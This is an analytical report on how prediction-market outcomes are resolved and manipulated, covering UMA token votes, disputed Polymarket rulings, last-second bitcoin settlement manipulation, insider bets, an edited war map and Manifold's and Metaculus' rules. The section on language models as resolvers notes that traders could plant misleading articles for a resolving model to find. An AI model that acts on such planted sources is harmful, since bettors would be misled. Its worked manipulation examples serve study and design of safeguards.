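Suppose such a group finds a market where YES is clearly correct and buys 2 million NO shares at $0.05 each, for $100,000. It then votes NO and collects $2 million, a profit of $1.9 million. Because it has won the vote, it pays no penalty and receives the honest voters' penalties. Its only other cost is any fall in the value of its own tokens, so the scheme is profitable unless the tokens lose more than about 25% of their value.

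UMA expects a much larger fall. It argues that because voters must wait a week to withdraw staked tokens, the price would collapse before they could sell. This is plausible after an obvious fraud. But if the dispute was about an ambiguous rule, buyers might not agree that there had been a fraud, and the price might barely move. The deterrent also weakens as the token gets cheaper. By May 2026, UMA's token had lost 98% of its value since its 2021 peak, while the bets it was supposed to protect had grown enormously. Rahman and colleagues warn of a possible spiral in which successful attacks lower the token's price and make further attacks cheaper.

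Liu and colleagues checked how many real markets were large enough to attack. They used open interest, the value of all outstanding positions in a market, as the most that attackers could gain. To make an attack unprofitable, the total stake behind the vote has to be at least

open interest / 0.65

so that the 65% needed to control the vote is worth as much as the possible gain. A market with $6.5 million in open interest therefore needs $10 million in stake. Of 3,029 disputed markets, 24 had more at stake than it would take to control the vote.

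That is under 1%, but the estimate could be wrong in either direction. Attackers could rarely buy every winning share at close to zero, so open interest overstates their likely gain. But the formula also counts their whole stake as lost, whereas UMA takes nothing from a winning majority. The same tokens can also decide several markets at once, so a group could combine the gains from several smaller attacks.

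### Three contested rulings

The clearest apparent failure among the best-known disputes involved the smallest market, with about $7 million in volume. It was a March 2025 market on whether Ukraine would agree to a US mineral deal before April. Someone proposed YES although no qualifying agreement existed. Others disputed the proposal, but voters chose YES anyway. Liu and colleagues consider the ruling wrong because public evidence showed that the event had not happened. Rahman and colleagues cite it as an example of large token holders visibly backing a wrong answer, which can make others afraid to vote for the truth.

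The dispute about Volodymyr Zelensky's clothes was larger and harder to judge. The Defiant puts the trading volume at $237 million. Traders bet on whether the Ukrainian president would wear a suit between 22 May and 30 June 2025, and he attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. Some traders called this a suit, while others pointed to the lack of a tie or a matching set. Better evidence would not have settled the dispute, because everyone could see the same photographs. The market resolved NO, and traders who had bet on YES complained that a few large voters had imposed their own view (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026, *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*). Lambur denied any manipulation.

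A dispute in June 2026 was about whether a sale had to be confirmed before a market's deadline. Traders had bet on whether Strategy, a company known for its large bitcoin holdings, would sell any bitcoin by 31 May. The company disclosed a sale in a filing after the deadline. YES bettors argued that the filing confirmed a sale before the deadline, and NO bettors replied that nobody had confirmed it in time. On 1 June, Polymarket added a note to the market page: "Confirmation achieved outside of the market's time frame does not qualify." The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* describes the angry response when the vote went to NO. The Defiant puts the market's volume at $85 million.

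Anyone who read the market's price as the chance of a sale by 31 May was therefore misled, even if the voters followed the rules exactly. It is also unclear how much of this decision the voters made themselves. According to Polymarket's documentation, its clarifications "cannot change the fundamental intent of the question", but voters are supposed to consider them, and each voter knows that the others have seen the same clarification. In the Strategy and Trump–Xi disputes, the final ruling followed Polymarket's clarification.

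Judging by Nechepurenko's data, late notes like these are unusual. In 83% of the 1,711 cases where a clarification could be matched to a request for an answer, the clarification came after the request had opened but before anyone had proposed an answer. Polymarket has also stepped in after a vote, in a case Devor mentions where it refunded traders because it believed UMA's voters had got the answer wrong.

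These disputes became famous because they were large and angered people, so they don't show how often UMA's voters make mistakes. Vigna (2026) reports in *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* that a lawsuit in July 2026 alleged that Polymarket's resolution process was open to manipulation. A court may be able to obtain private messages and voters' identities, which blockchain records do not contain.

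### Appeals and smaller panels

A company can instead settle its own disputes. Kalshi does this, and Polymarket's separate US platform does not use UMA. Traders then know who is responsible, but they have to trust that company. For simple bets on whether an asset's price will rise or fall, Polymarket uses an automatic data feed, so there is nothing to vote on. Traders can still try to manipulate the price the feed records.

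Liu and colleagues would keep the vote but add an appeal. Before each vote, their system would calculate how much stake the market needs and offer voters a reward for taking part. If voters committed too little stake, the vote would not go ahead. Anyone who thought a ruling was wrong could then post a bond and ask a trusted reviewer to examine it. Voters who had backed a wrong answer would lose the stake they had committed, which would be used to compensate traders who had lost money.

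In simulations based on past disputes, rewards totaling $120 per market were enough for 99% of the markets with sufficient stake if checking the evidence cost each voter about $1 on average. At $4 per voter, the required total was about $480, less than one forfeited $750 bond.

This would fix the most serious weakness in UMA's penalties, because a dishonest majority could lose more than it gained. But it works only if the question has a right answer and the reviewer always finds it. It would have worked well for the Ukrainian mineral deal. Whether Zelensky's jacket counted as a suit was a matter of opinion, so the reviewer would only have added another opinion, and voters might have lost their stakes for honestly disagreeing.

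Rahman and colleagues favour drawing a random panel for each dispute, with a larger panel on appeal. This would make it harder for traders to arrange to judge their own markets. However, a draw weighted by tokens would still pick the largest holders most often, and an unweighted draw would reward people for splitting their tokens among many wallets. Schemes with better theoretical guarantees, such as those based on peer prediction, have not been used in practice in these markets. Rahman and colleagues attribute this partly to the schemes' complexity and to the ease of creating fake identities.

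### Language models as resolvers

A language model has no money on the outcome and can read the evidence for less than a cent. Developers have therefore started testing models as resolvers, with fairly good results on ordinary questions. In a study by the oracle company Chainlink, which Rahman and colleagues summarise, a model correctly answered 89.3% of 1,660 Polymarket questions. It scored 99.7% on sport but only 84.3% on politics. UMA's own bot is right about 90% of the time, according to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026). That is not accurate enough to resolve every market automatically, given that traders dispute only about 1% of the answers people now propose.

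Disputed questions are the more relevant test. Wen and colleagues gave five models 259 Polymarket markets that had been disputed at least once, and told them to use only information from before the ruling. DeepSeek V3.1 did best, agreeing with the official resolution 89.58% of the time, while the worst model agreed 71.43% of the time.

These figures measure agreement with the existing system, not accuracy. A model whose answer matched the ruling on the Ukrainian mineral deal would gain a point for repeating an apparent mistake. The sample also included markets with only one dispute, which can resolve without a vote. The models' agreement with UMA's voters on the hardest questions could therefore be much lower than 90%.

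Wen and colleagues also asked models to predict from a market's rules whether it would be disputed. The best model was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers conclude that disputes arise mainly from unexpected events and conflicting reports, not from wording that looks unclear in advance. If so, a platform can't rely on a model to catch most problematic questions before trading starts.

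Kota tested whether several models could correct each other's mistakes, using 1,189 questions from Kalshi and giving every model the same search results.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best single model | 82.42% |
| Three models voting separately, weighted by confidence | 83.43% |
| Three models voting after a debate | about 76% |
| Only questions on which all three agreed with high confidence (47% of the total) | 97.87% |

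Voting helped little because the models tended to make the same mistakes. Debate made the models less accurate because one that was confident and wrong often persuaded one that had been right. UMA voters who argue on Discord before they vote could have the same problem, although nobody seems to have measured it.

The last row suggests that it would be sensible for models to settle the easy questions and people to decide the rest. But the combined figures imply that the weighted vote was right on only about 71% of the remaining questions, which are presumably the ones traders would dispute. People with bets would still have a reason to influence whoever ruled on them.

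All these tests used models from 2025 or earlier, some of them small and cheap, so current models would probably do better. Greater accuracy would not remove every conflict of interest, though. Whoever chooses the model, writes its instructions and decides which sources it can read could have a bet. Traders could also plant false or misleading articles for the model to find. If they know which model will decide the dispute, they can ask it the question before betting, and then they are forecasting the model's answer instead of the event.

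## Cases and data on traders who changed the outcome or its source

When a bet settles automatically on a price, a trader can change the outcome by moving that price at the right moment. The best evidence of traders doing this comes from *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, which studies the five-minute bitcoin contracts that Polymarket launched on 12 February 2026.

Each contract pays $1 if bitcoin's price at the end of a five-minute window is at or above its price at the start, and nothing otherwise. A new window opens every five minutes, day and night. Until August 2026, each contract settled on a single reading of the price at the closing moment. The reading came from Chainlink, which combines prices from many exchanges. Even so, a large order on the biggest exchange, Binance, soon affects the combined price because traders quickly close any gap between exchanges.

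### Why a last-second order can pay

In a typical window, people traded about 105,000 contracts on Polymarket and $3.15 million of bitcoin on Binance. Although the Binance market is much larger, a trader trying to change the outcome has to move bitcoin's price only for an instant, and usually not very far, because in half of all windows the price ended within 0.07% of where it started.

Suppose a trader holds 5,000 contracts that pay if bitcoin rises, and with ten seconds left bitcoin's price is slightly too low for them to pay. The trader buys $300,000 worth of bitcoin, which raises the price, and sells it after the close at a 0.05% loss. That costs $150 plus exchange fees. If the purchase makes the contracts 30 percentage points more likely to pay, it adds $1,500 to their expected value, so it easily meets the condition for profitable interference.

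The researchers compared the last ten seconds of each window with the same moments between July and early October 2025, before Polymarket offered any bitcoin contracts of this kind. Relative to the rest of the window, they found that:

- The imbalance between buying and selling on Binance was 50% larger.
- Bitcoin's price moved 15% more.
- Dealers offered to trade 5% more bitcoin near the current price, as the researchers' model predicts when late orders carry less information.
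- About a tenth of the final price movement reversed within ten seconds of the close. There had been no such reversal in 2025.

The reversal matters because a price that moves on real news should usually stay at its new level. The pattern was also much stronger when the bet was still undecided. In about 6% of windows, Polymarket's price was between 0.40 and 0.60 ten seconds before the close. The late jump in orders was 3.9 times as large in these windows as in the others, and about a quarter of the price movement reversed. A general change in bitcoin trading in early 2026 could explain a difference from 2025, but not why the orders arrived mainly when they could decide a bet.

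### What the late orders changed and who paid

To see whether these orders changed results, the researchers labelled a window "manipulated" if its final imbalance on Binance was at least 16 times the typical ten-second imbalance earlier in the window. Of the 16,073 windows up to 8 April, 1,613 met this threshold. They were more common overnight and at weekends, when fewer people trade and moving the price costs less.

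The table shows how often the less likely side won, depending on how confident Polymarket's traders were ten seconds before the close.

| Price of the favourite | Underdog's win rate in normal windows | Underdog's win rate after a large late push in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.60 | 41.4% | 65.4% |
| 0.60–0.70 | 29.1% | 68.3% |
| 0.70–0.80 | 17.7% | 54.3% |
| 0.80–0.90 | 8.7% | 54.4% |
| 0.90–1.00 | 1.0% | 34.2% |

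These figures show that large late orders decided many bets, but they don't show why traders placed them, since a big purchase of bitcoin raises its price whatever the buyer's motive. The evidence that traders meant to decide the bets is that the orders came so late, were largest in windows where the outcome was still undecided, and moved the price only briefly.

Hedging, the most obvious innocent explanation, does not fit the orders on Binance well. A dealer who has sold many contracts that pay if bitcoin rises might buy bitcoin to offset the possible loss, but would normally do so gradually as the contracts sold, and these orders arrived in a burst at the end. The dealer also has little to hedge on bets that one side is at least 90% likely to win, because a small change in bitcoin's price barely affects the contract's value, yet late orders overturned a third of those bets.

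Polymarket's trades are public, so the researchers could also calculate each account's profits. They classed an account as a manipulator if it traded in at least five manipulated windows and made at least $2,000 in them overall.

| Group | Accounts | Profit in manipulated windows | Profit in normal windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classed as manipulators | 821 | $8.2 million | $0.1 million |
| Market makers | 227 | −$0.6 million | $3.1 million |
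| Everyone else | 242,107 | −$7.6 million | −$3.2 million |

The $8.2 million figure probably overestimates the profits from manipulation. A group chosen for its profits will include some people who were merely lucky, and because one trader's gain is another's loss, removing the winners also makes everyone else look worse. The records show who held the contracts but not who bought the bitcoin on Binance, so the researchers never observed the same person doing both. The evidence of manipulation is strong overall but much weaker against any particular account.

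### Longer contracts and averaged prices

Over a longer window, bitcoin's price has more time to move away from its starting point, so a late order is less likely to decide the bet. In the researchers' model, manipulators still buy longer contracts but rarely find the price close enough to the starting point to be worth pushing. Polymarket's fifteen-minute contracts, which settled in the same way as the five-minute ones, support this. The late imbalance on Binance grew by only about 7% for the fifteen-minute contracts, with no detectable reversal afterwards, compared with 50% for the five-minute contracts.

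Polymarket chose a different remedy, which was to settle these contracts on an average price. It announced the change a month after the first version of the study appeared on 30 June 2026. From 7 August, the average for five-minute contracts covered the previous 30 seconds, and from 14 August it covered the previous 60. Under the 60-second average, an order that shifts the price for only the last ten seconds has a sixth of its former effect on the settlement price.

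The researchers compared the 79 days before the switch with the 79 days after the 60-second rule began:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in the late imbalance on Binance since 2025 | 30% | 13% |
| Late jump in undecided windows, relative to other windows | 3.3 times as large | No detectable difference |
| Underdog's win rate after a late push against a favourite priced at 0.90 or more | 27.1% | 2.5% |
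| Profit in manipulated windows of 921 accounts classed as manipulators before the switch | $7.4 million | $8,000 |

The large fall in profits is hard to interpret because the researchers had chosen these accounts for their earlier success, and a group that had merely been lucky would also have done worse later. Only 323 of the accounts were still trading. The fall in the underdog's win rate follows largely from the arithmetic of averaging. The change in undecided windows is more informative, because the new rule still allowed late orders on Binance but made them less useful for winning a bet, and people stopped concentrating them where they had been most useful.

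Press reports about the study may also have discouraged some manipulators, although the reports began about three weeks before the switch. The researchers found little sign that traders had adapted by spreading their orders over the whole minute.

### How researchers detected match-fixing in sumo

Economists had already used a similar method to detect match-fixing in sport. In *Winning Isn't Everything*, Duggan and Levitt (2002) studied Japanese sumo, in which top wrestlers fight 15 bouts per tournament. The eighth win secures a winning record and improves a wrestler's ranking about four times as much as a typical win. A wrestler with seven wins and seven losses therefore has much more to gain from the last bout than an opponent with eight wins has to lose, so both can benefit from fixing the result.

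About 12% of wrestlers finished with seven wins and 26% with eight, whereas each figure would be 19.6% if every bout were a coin toss. Wrestlers might have tried harder when the eighth win was at stake, so Duggan and Levitt also looked at later bouts. When the same two wrestlers next met, the one who had won the crucial bout lost more often than expected, as if repaying a favour. The suspicious wins also disappeared when the media were paying attention to match-fixing, which is hard to explain by greater effort.

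These statistics could not prove that any particular bout was fixed. Direct evidence of match-fixing in sumo came in 2011, when police found text messages in which wrestlers had arranged results.

The method needs many similar contracts in which the reward for changing the result varies sharply. Polymarket offers 288 such bitcoin contracts a day. Wars and political decisions don't produce enough similar contracts, so researchers studying those markets usually have to look for suspicious bets instead.

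### What winning long shots can show

The Anti-Corruption Data Collective searched for suspicious bets in 435,672 markets that settled between January 2021 and mid-March 2026 (*Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets*, 2026). About 5% of the markets were political, and the Collective sorted these by their "outcome makers", the people whose decisions or actions determine the result.

It also examined long shots, which it defined as purchases of at least $2,500 by one account within an hour at an average price of $0.35 or less.

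| Outcome maker | Typical subjects | Share of political markets | Average volume per market | Long shots that won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A group or institution | Military action, interest rates, appointments | 34.0% | $1.09 million | 27.6% |
| An individual politician | What someone says or attends | 40.4% | $0.08 million | 14.7% |
| The public | Elections, approval ratings | 25.6% | $1.89 million | 23.5% |

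The Collective considers this group of markets the most vulnerable to insiders because many people may help prepare an official decision. The group made up less than 2% of settled markets but had more than $8 billion in trading volume. Within it, 52% of long shots in military and defence markets won, when no more than 35% should have if the prices had been accurate. Across Polymarket, 14% of long shots won.

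The 52% is suspicious, but some of the wins behind it were not independent. Before the US strike on Iranian nuclear sites on 21 June 2025, eight accounts placed 19 long shots on three markets with different deadlines. That one strike made all 19 bets win, earning the accounts $1.8 million. The Collective also measured time back from each market's resolution, not from the event, so some winning bets may have come from people who had just read the news.

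Other winners may have been copying potential insiders. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Prediction market traders mimic potential military insiders, threatening operational security*, a follow-up to the report, identified 152 accounts in military markets that specialised in one or two subjects and won at least 75% of their long shots. More than half of the accounts with this profile had placed their first long shot within two days of joining Polymarket. High-volume traders and bots then appeared to follow these accounts' bets. One would expect an insider to have a short history and a high success rate, but someone who opened an account and got lucky once would also have both.

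Such signs can mislead, as a case from the 2026 US Senate elections shows. *Onchain data casts doubt on insider-trading theory* (Abrams, 2026) describes a New York Times report about a trader who bet heavily on candidates before the release of polls that favoured them. Abrams found that the trader had a long history of large, risky bets and may have placed $153,000 of the bets in question ten minutes after one of the polls came out. The trader also held the bets until election day. The Collective treats holding a bet to the end as a sign of an insider, which makes sense if the insider knows the outcome. But someone who knew only a poll's results in advance would have had good reason to sell once the poll moved the price.

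Even proof of inside knowledge would not show that anyone changed the outcome, because an officer who learned the date of a strike could place the same bet as a commander who chose the date to win the bet. To tell them apart, an investigator would need evidence from outside the trading records, such as a strike order that the commander changed after buying the contracts.

Markets with precise dates make changing the outcome easier and more profitable. Someone who could not start or prevent a military attack might still be able to delay it until the next morning. In 56 markets on Israeli attacks on Yemen, the average YES price was $0.43 when the period was longer than a week but $0.10 when the question named a single day. At $0.10, a successful $1,000 bet makes a $9,000 profit.

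In the markets that one politician controls, only 14.7% of long shots won. This is somewhat reassuring, because long shots should win unusually often if many politicians or their friends were making large bets on unlikely words and then arranging for somebody to say them. But there were only 422 long shots, and the Collective's method would miss anyone who bet less than $2,500.

### Words chosen to settle a bet

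Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, openly settled bets on which words would come up during its earnings call on 30 October 2025. He ended the call with the words "Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking and Web3". According to Bloomberg Law's *Coinbase CEO Stunt Exposes Prediction Market Vulnerability* (2025), people had placed $84,000 of these bets on Kalshi and Polymarket.

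Nobody appears to have shown that Armstrong had bet on the result, so this is not a proven case of manipulation for profit. But it shows how little control the other traders had. Someone could have studied Coinbase's business for weeks, correctly judged that there was no reason to mention Web3, and still lost. Armstrong did say the words, so the record was accurate.

### An edited map and a threatened reporter

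In November 2025, somebody changed a map that Polymarket was using to settle a bet on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian city of Myrnohrad by 15 November. The map was published by the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a research organisation in Washington. Traders had wagered $1.3 million, according to investingLive's *Event markets are begging to be gamed. Here is an example* (2025). Under the rules in Struct's *Will Russia capture Myrnohrad by November 15*, the answer was YES if the map showed any part of a particular road junction in red by the deadline, even if Russia later lost control of it.

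The map briefly showed a Russian advance that had not happened. 404 Media's *Unauthorized Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* reports that the advance vanished from the map after the market resolved. Two days after the deadline, ISW (2025) apologised for an "unauthorized and unapproved edit" and said it had removed the edit before the next day's work began.

ISW has confirmed the edit, but nobody has publicly proved the motive. Responsible Statecraft, an online magazine, notes that ISW's statement did not mention betting. The Ukrainian technology site dev.ua reports that a map worker's name disappeared from ISW's website on the day of the statement and that, according to its sources, ISW had fired the person. ISW would not comment on the dismissal. The timing of the edit is also uncertain. 404 Media puts it on the morning of 15 November, while ISW puts it during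 the following night, which could mean before or after the market's 11:59 p.m. deadline.

In March 2026, bettors threatened a journalist to try to make him change a news report. Techdirt's *Prediction Markets Promised Better Information* (2026) retells the account of the journalist, Emanuel Fabian, a military correspondent for The Times of Israel. Fabian had reported that an Iranian missile hit open ground near Jerusalem on 10 March. Traders had wagered more than $14 million on a Polymarket question about when Iran would strike Israel, and intercepted missiles did not count. Some of them would gain if Fabian changed his report to say the missile had been intercepted.

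Fabian received polite requests for a correction, then death threats that mentioned family members. One sender claimed they could lose $900,000 and promised to spend at least that much to "finish" Fabian. Fabian had not agreed to change the story, but somebody circulated a fake screenshot showing such an agreement. Another journalist approached Fabian on behalf of an acquaintance, who later admitted having a bet and offered the journalist a share of the winnings. This is Fabian's own account, and the people who sent the threats may have used false names, so their identities are much less clear than what they wanted.

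### Which questions are most exposed

A question is easiest to manipulate when one person can decide the answer with almost no effort, as Armstrong did by saying five words. Markets on what politicians will say or post are similarly easy to manipulate. The Collective found that they made up 36% of political markets but only 1% of the money traded, or about $37,000 per market. Small stakes limit what a manipulator can win, but they don't protect a market if changing the answer takes no effort.

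Large stakes make more expensive or riskier methods of manipulation worthwhile. Few people would threaten a reporter over $50, but someone might over $900,000. This is particularly dangerous when a bet worth millions depends on a source that was never intended for gambling. According to dev.ua, ISW does not approve of the use of its maps for betting. It has no reason to protect the map data for every road junction as carefully as an exchange would protect a price.

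Using several sources helps only if they are independent. Chainlink combined prices from many exchanges, but one large order could still affect them all. Five newspapers that repeat one correspondent's report provide little protection if someone persuades the correspondent to change it.

Requiring a result to last can help more. Polymarket did this for bitcoin when it replaced a single reading with a one-minute average. If the road junction had needed to stay red for two days, the edit that ISW removed within hours would not have counted. Such a rule would also make traders wait longer for their money and exclude a real but brief capture.

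Military decisions usually involve many people, which makes them harder for one trader to change but lets more people learn of them early. A platform that banned only questions under one person's control would therefore still allow many of the markets in which long shots have won suspiciously often.

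## Rules on platforms where users write and resolve questions

Unlike Polymarket, Manifold has always let users resolve the questions they write and bet on. Co-founder James Grugett recalls that "literally everyone" the founders told about this plan thought it was crazy, including partners at Y Combinator, a prominent startup investor.

### Why Manifold put authors in charge

Manifold's founders wanted to allow questions that other sites rejected. A site that requires objective answers has to exclude questions like whether someone will enjoy moving to Miami, and a site that reviews every question can publish only as many as its reviewers have time to read. Grugett considers the lack of such review a big part of Manifold's success.

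At launch, the founders admitted that an author might lie about the outcome and leave traders with no recourse. They expected reputation to keep authors honest, since traders could stop betting with anyone who cheated. Early critics replied that an author could bet through a second account, and that nobody else can check the answer to a personal question, such as whether the author enjoyed Miami. Defenders answered that strangers rarely bet much on personal questions, so an author would gain little by cheating.

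Even on questions that anyone can check, a dishonest author can keep a good reputation for a long time unless traders examine individual rulings. Suppose an author writes markets on events that each have a 90% chance of happening, and falsely resolves as NO one in ten of those that happen. The share of NO answers rises from 10% to 19%. Someone who only compared prices with answers would need about 45 such markets before the excess reached two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out chance. The Manifold users in Chen and colleagues' data had written an average of fewer than four questions each about their own futures.

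Manifold's *Community FAQ*, compiled by a user, began its September 2022 answer about what happens if an author resolves a market incorrectly with the word "Nothing." Traders could look up an author's past rulings and avoid the author's markets if they didn't like them. Authors could bet in their own markets, and the FAQ encouraged insider trading, but it included a warning that an author who bet everything on the right answer just before closing might scare traders off.

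### How moderators gained the power to overrule authors

A later version of the FAQ said that resolutions were irreversible and that Manifold would generally not intervene "outside of exceptional circumstances". As of April 2026, Manifold still let authors use their own judgement, but its moderators could overturn a ruling in exceptional circumstances, such as abuse or a clear mistake.

A guide that Manifold wrote for its moderators gives the details:

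| What the author did | What moderators should do |
|---|---|
| Resolved too early, but probably correctly | Ask the author to reopen the market, and otherwise leave it alone for now |
| Gave an answer that everyone agrees is wrong | Correct it and warn the author |
| Gave a weak but defensible answer | Suggest a change, but leave the decision to the author |
| Profited heavily from an ambiguous ruling for the first time | Give a warning, unless the fraud is very obvious |
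| Committed fraud or did the same thing again | Correct the answer or, if it is ambiguous, cancel the market, and report the author for a possible fine or ban |

A student who holds YES shares in their own question about finishing a thesis, and resolves it YES after completing only a rough draft, would probably keep the winnings the first time. Authors choose the wording of their questions, and vaguer wording gives them more freedom in deciding the outcome.

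If an author has disappeared and the answer is unclear, three moderators must all agree on how to resolve the market. Otherwise they cancel it. The guide has no instruction for moderators who hold shares in the market. For authors who misbehave, Manifold's *Mod Powers* lists a ban on creating, editing and resolving markets. A separate ban covers betting, so moderators can stop an author from resolving markets but still let them trade.

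Market creators on Manifold have also lost the power to cancel their own markets, which had let them escape losing bets and recover what they paid to create the market. *Mantic Monday 5/13/24* (2024), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reported that Manifold would ban these cancellations because it planned to offer prizes worth real money. Cancelling a market takes back any profit that traders made by selling shares early, which is a problem if they have already withdrawn the money.

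The real-money markets ended in March 2025, according to the encyclopedia article *Manifold (prediction market)*, but the restriction on cancelling was still in force in April 2026. The restriction also causes trouble for honest authors, such as someone who asks "If I read this book, will I like it?" and needs to cancel the market because they never read the book.

Authors can also recover part of a loss despite the restriction, because they can still resolve a market to a percentage if they have a good justification. An author who paid 60 mana for 100 YES shares loses all 60 if the market resolves NO, but gets 40 back by declaring the goal 40% complete and resolving the market to 40%.

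While Manifold had real-money markets, it did not let question authors resolve them. Under its *Sweepstakes FAQ*, staff resolved the real-money version of a question, and the author resolved the play-money version on the same page. Comparing the two sets of resolutions would show how often authors and staff disagreed, but nobody appears to have published such a comparison. The results would probably make authors look more reliable than they usually are, because Manifold preferred clear questions by people with good records for its real-money markets.

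### Authors who bet on questions they control

Manifold handles personal questions mainly by letting moderators exclude them from its rankings. Under the guidance in place in January 2026, markets count toward the site's competitive leagues by default. Moderators can exclude a market whose answer only the author and close friends can know, such as "Will I eat pizza tonight?", or one that refers to itself, for instance by asking how many people will bet on it. People can still bet on an unranked market and win mana, but they can't take out loans against their shares in it.

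A personal market can stay in the rankings if the author doesn't trade, gives friends no inside advantage and says at the outset what concrete evidence will settle it. The thesis student could qualify by not betting and promising to post the university's receipt. Not betting removes the student's chance to profit from giving up, and the receipt makes a false ruling easy to spot. Neither step addresses the problem of the flatmate and the laptop charger. An author who wants mana and doesn't care about the leagues also has little reason to accept these conditions.

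Xmarket, another site where users create markets, is stricter and typically rejects both kinds of question. According to Xmarket's *Resolving markets*, authors can only propose an answer, traders then have 24 hours to dispute it, and moderators make the final decision.

People still disagree about whether authors should bet at all. In one argument, a user who had written a market about a possible lawsuit held YES shares and had revised the criteria several times. The user said that every revision had made YES less likely, and that Manifold could easily ban authors from betting, or add a warning, if it saw a problem. A critic who worked in finance replied that doing anything similar in a real-money market would almost certainly be illegal. In the critic's experience, authors who bet were predictably unfair in their rulings. The critic added that authors who didn't disclose their bets deserved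 harsher judgement.

A revision that hurts the author's own position is reassuring but not conclusive, because the author can also trade before announcing a revision. If YES shares trade at 0.60 and narrower criteria will lower the price to 0.45, the author can buy NO shares at about 0.40, publish the new criteria and sell at about 0.55. The author then has no shares when the market resolves and can rule honestly, so a moderator looking for false resolutions would find nothing wrong.

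The case for letting authors bet is that they often know the most, as the records of self-markets and of the market on the AI extinction statement suggest. Their bets can also provide liquidity, which small markets need. *A Manifold market leaked the AI extinction statement* describes bets of about 300 mana, or $3, that caused visible spikes in the price. But an author can provide liquidity without betting, by adding mana to the automated market maker's pool. This still gives the author some stake in the price, because the further it moves, the less mana they get back.

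Manifold has published traders' names alongside their bets since June 2022, so anyone can check whether an author has a stake, unless the author uses a second account. Some authors also restrict themselves voluntarily. For example, the author of a market about Manifold's next change of business model promised not to bet "to maintain market integrity" and to settle unclear cases by a poll. Manifold's staff have considered letting authors appoint someone else to resolve their markets, which some authors already do informally.

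### Markets that resolve to their own price

Some Manifold authors have resolved questions to the market's closing price to avoid judging the outcome themselves. Manifold's *Self-resolving*, a guide for authors, describes this as generally a bad idea, "as many experiments have demonstrated". It doesn't give the results, so this is more a report of users' experience than a test. Self-resolving markets did better in Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams' urn experiment, where nobody had a reason to want a particular price.

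The guide recommends a poll instead, and considers polls mostly but not completely resistant to manipulation. A poll has an advantage over UMA's votes if each person has one vote, however much they have bet. But voters can still have bets, and small polls are easy to swing. Three more votes for the losing side would reverse an 11 to 9 result.

It also suggests resolving the question properly with some probability and cancelling the market otherwise. This suits questions that are expensive to answer, such as whether a medical trial would succeed. If the chance of running the trial is 10%, a trader who buys at 0.50 and believes the true probability is 70% expects to earn 0.02 per share instead of 0.20.

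That incentive is weak, but it encourages the right behavior. A trader gains nothing from the closing price itself, because cancelling refunds every bet and reverses any profit from early sales. Unfortunately, this approach conflicts with Manifold's current rules, under which authors should not create markets that they expect anyone to cancel.

For question authors who still want to use the closing price, the guide proposes combining a chance of external resolution with protection against last-minute trades, such as closing the market at a random time or only after trading has settled down. The guide's author thinks this is more complicated than a poll and probably easier to manipulate.

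The remaining option is for the author to promise to override the price if somebody seems to have manipulated it. According to the guide, this has worked acceptably in many low-stakes markets. It also brings back the judge that the self-resolving market was supposed to replace. That judge has to distinguish a manipulator from a trader with a strong opinion.

### Sites where staff decide the answer

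On Metaculus, any user can propose a question, but moderators choose which ones to publish and edit them before publication. Metaculus' *Question checklist* calls for careful review by two moderators or administrators if the subject is highly controversial. Only administrators can resolve public questions, and Metaculus' *Question writing* forbids questions that give this power to the author or another user. It also says the site rejects questions that would take administrators more than about 15 minutes to resolve, unless they are important enough.

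Metaculus is unlikely to accept a public question as subjective as whether somebody enjoyed a trip to Miami. Users can ask it privately, share it with up to 19 others and resolve it themselves, but the scores don't count toward their public record. Manifold's unranked markets are a similar compromise.

Metaculus cancels a question as ambiguous if nobody can establish what happened, and annuls it if the facts are clear but the question doesn't say how to treat them. It scores neither kind. This protects people who understood a vague question differently, but it can also create a bad incentive. Suppose a question resolves YES if somebody proves that a secret programme exists, and administrators would otherwise have to annul it because nobody can prove that it doesn't. Forecasters then risk nothing by reporting 100%, because their forecasts are scored only if the question resolves YES. Metaculus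 warns against questions with no realistic way to resolve NO.

Forecasters can ask Metaculus to correct a resolution. It requires stronger evidence for complaints about unclear criteria if nobody raised the problem while the question was open. This discourages forecasters who notice a loophole from keeping quiet until they know which interpretation helps their score. Metaculus also asks people who argue about a resolution to disclose what they stand to gain. For the questions it considers most important, roughly the top 1%, it can name a person or group in advance to decide the answer.

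Even an impartial resolver can't fix a badly worded question. *Mantic Monday 5/13/24* describes a Metaculus question about when the next war between great powers would begin. A great power was defined as any country in the top ten for military spending. Russia's invasion led Ukraine to spend so much on defence that it ranked eighth, so the existing war then counted as a war between great powers.

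The essay *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* criticises Manifold's vague questions. One commenter on it noted that many Metaculus questions still resolve ambiguously despite the review. Others argued that many people wouldn't ask questions on Manifold if it demanded the same precision. An engineer at Manifold largely agreed with the essay, saying that subjective rulings suit bets among friends but not questions with a bigger audience.

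The RAND Forecasting Initiative, a public forecasting programme, separated its forecasters from its resolvers but kept most of the roles within RAND. According to RAND's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2024), RAND's researchers and the policymakers they supported suggested topics, and the initiative's team wrote the questions and had "sole discretion" over the answers. RAND's analysts forecast alongside the public, and forecasters with strong records could earn a monthly stipend. When the initiative closed, RAND had published 409 questions and scored 298 of them.

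A RAND analyst could therefore propose a topic, forecast the outcome and then rely on colleagues to decide the answer. Most questions were about world events and many had an official data source, which limited the team's freedom in resolving them. A joint contest in 2025 had stricter rules on prize money. Anyone could take part, but only undergraduates could win a share of the $10,000 (Metaculus, 2025). This kept most employees of either organisation from winning money, although the rule was presumably meant to attract students.

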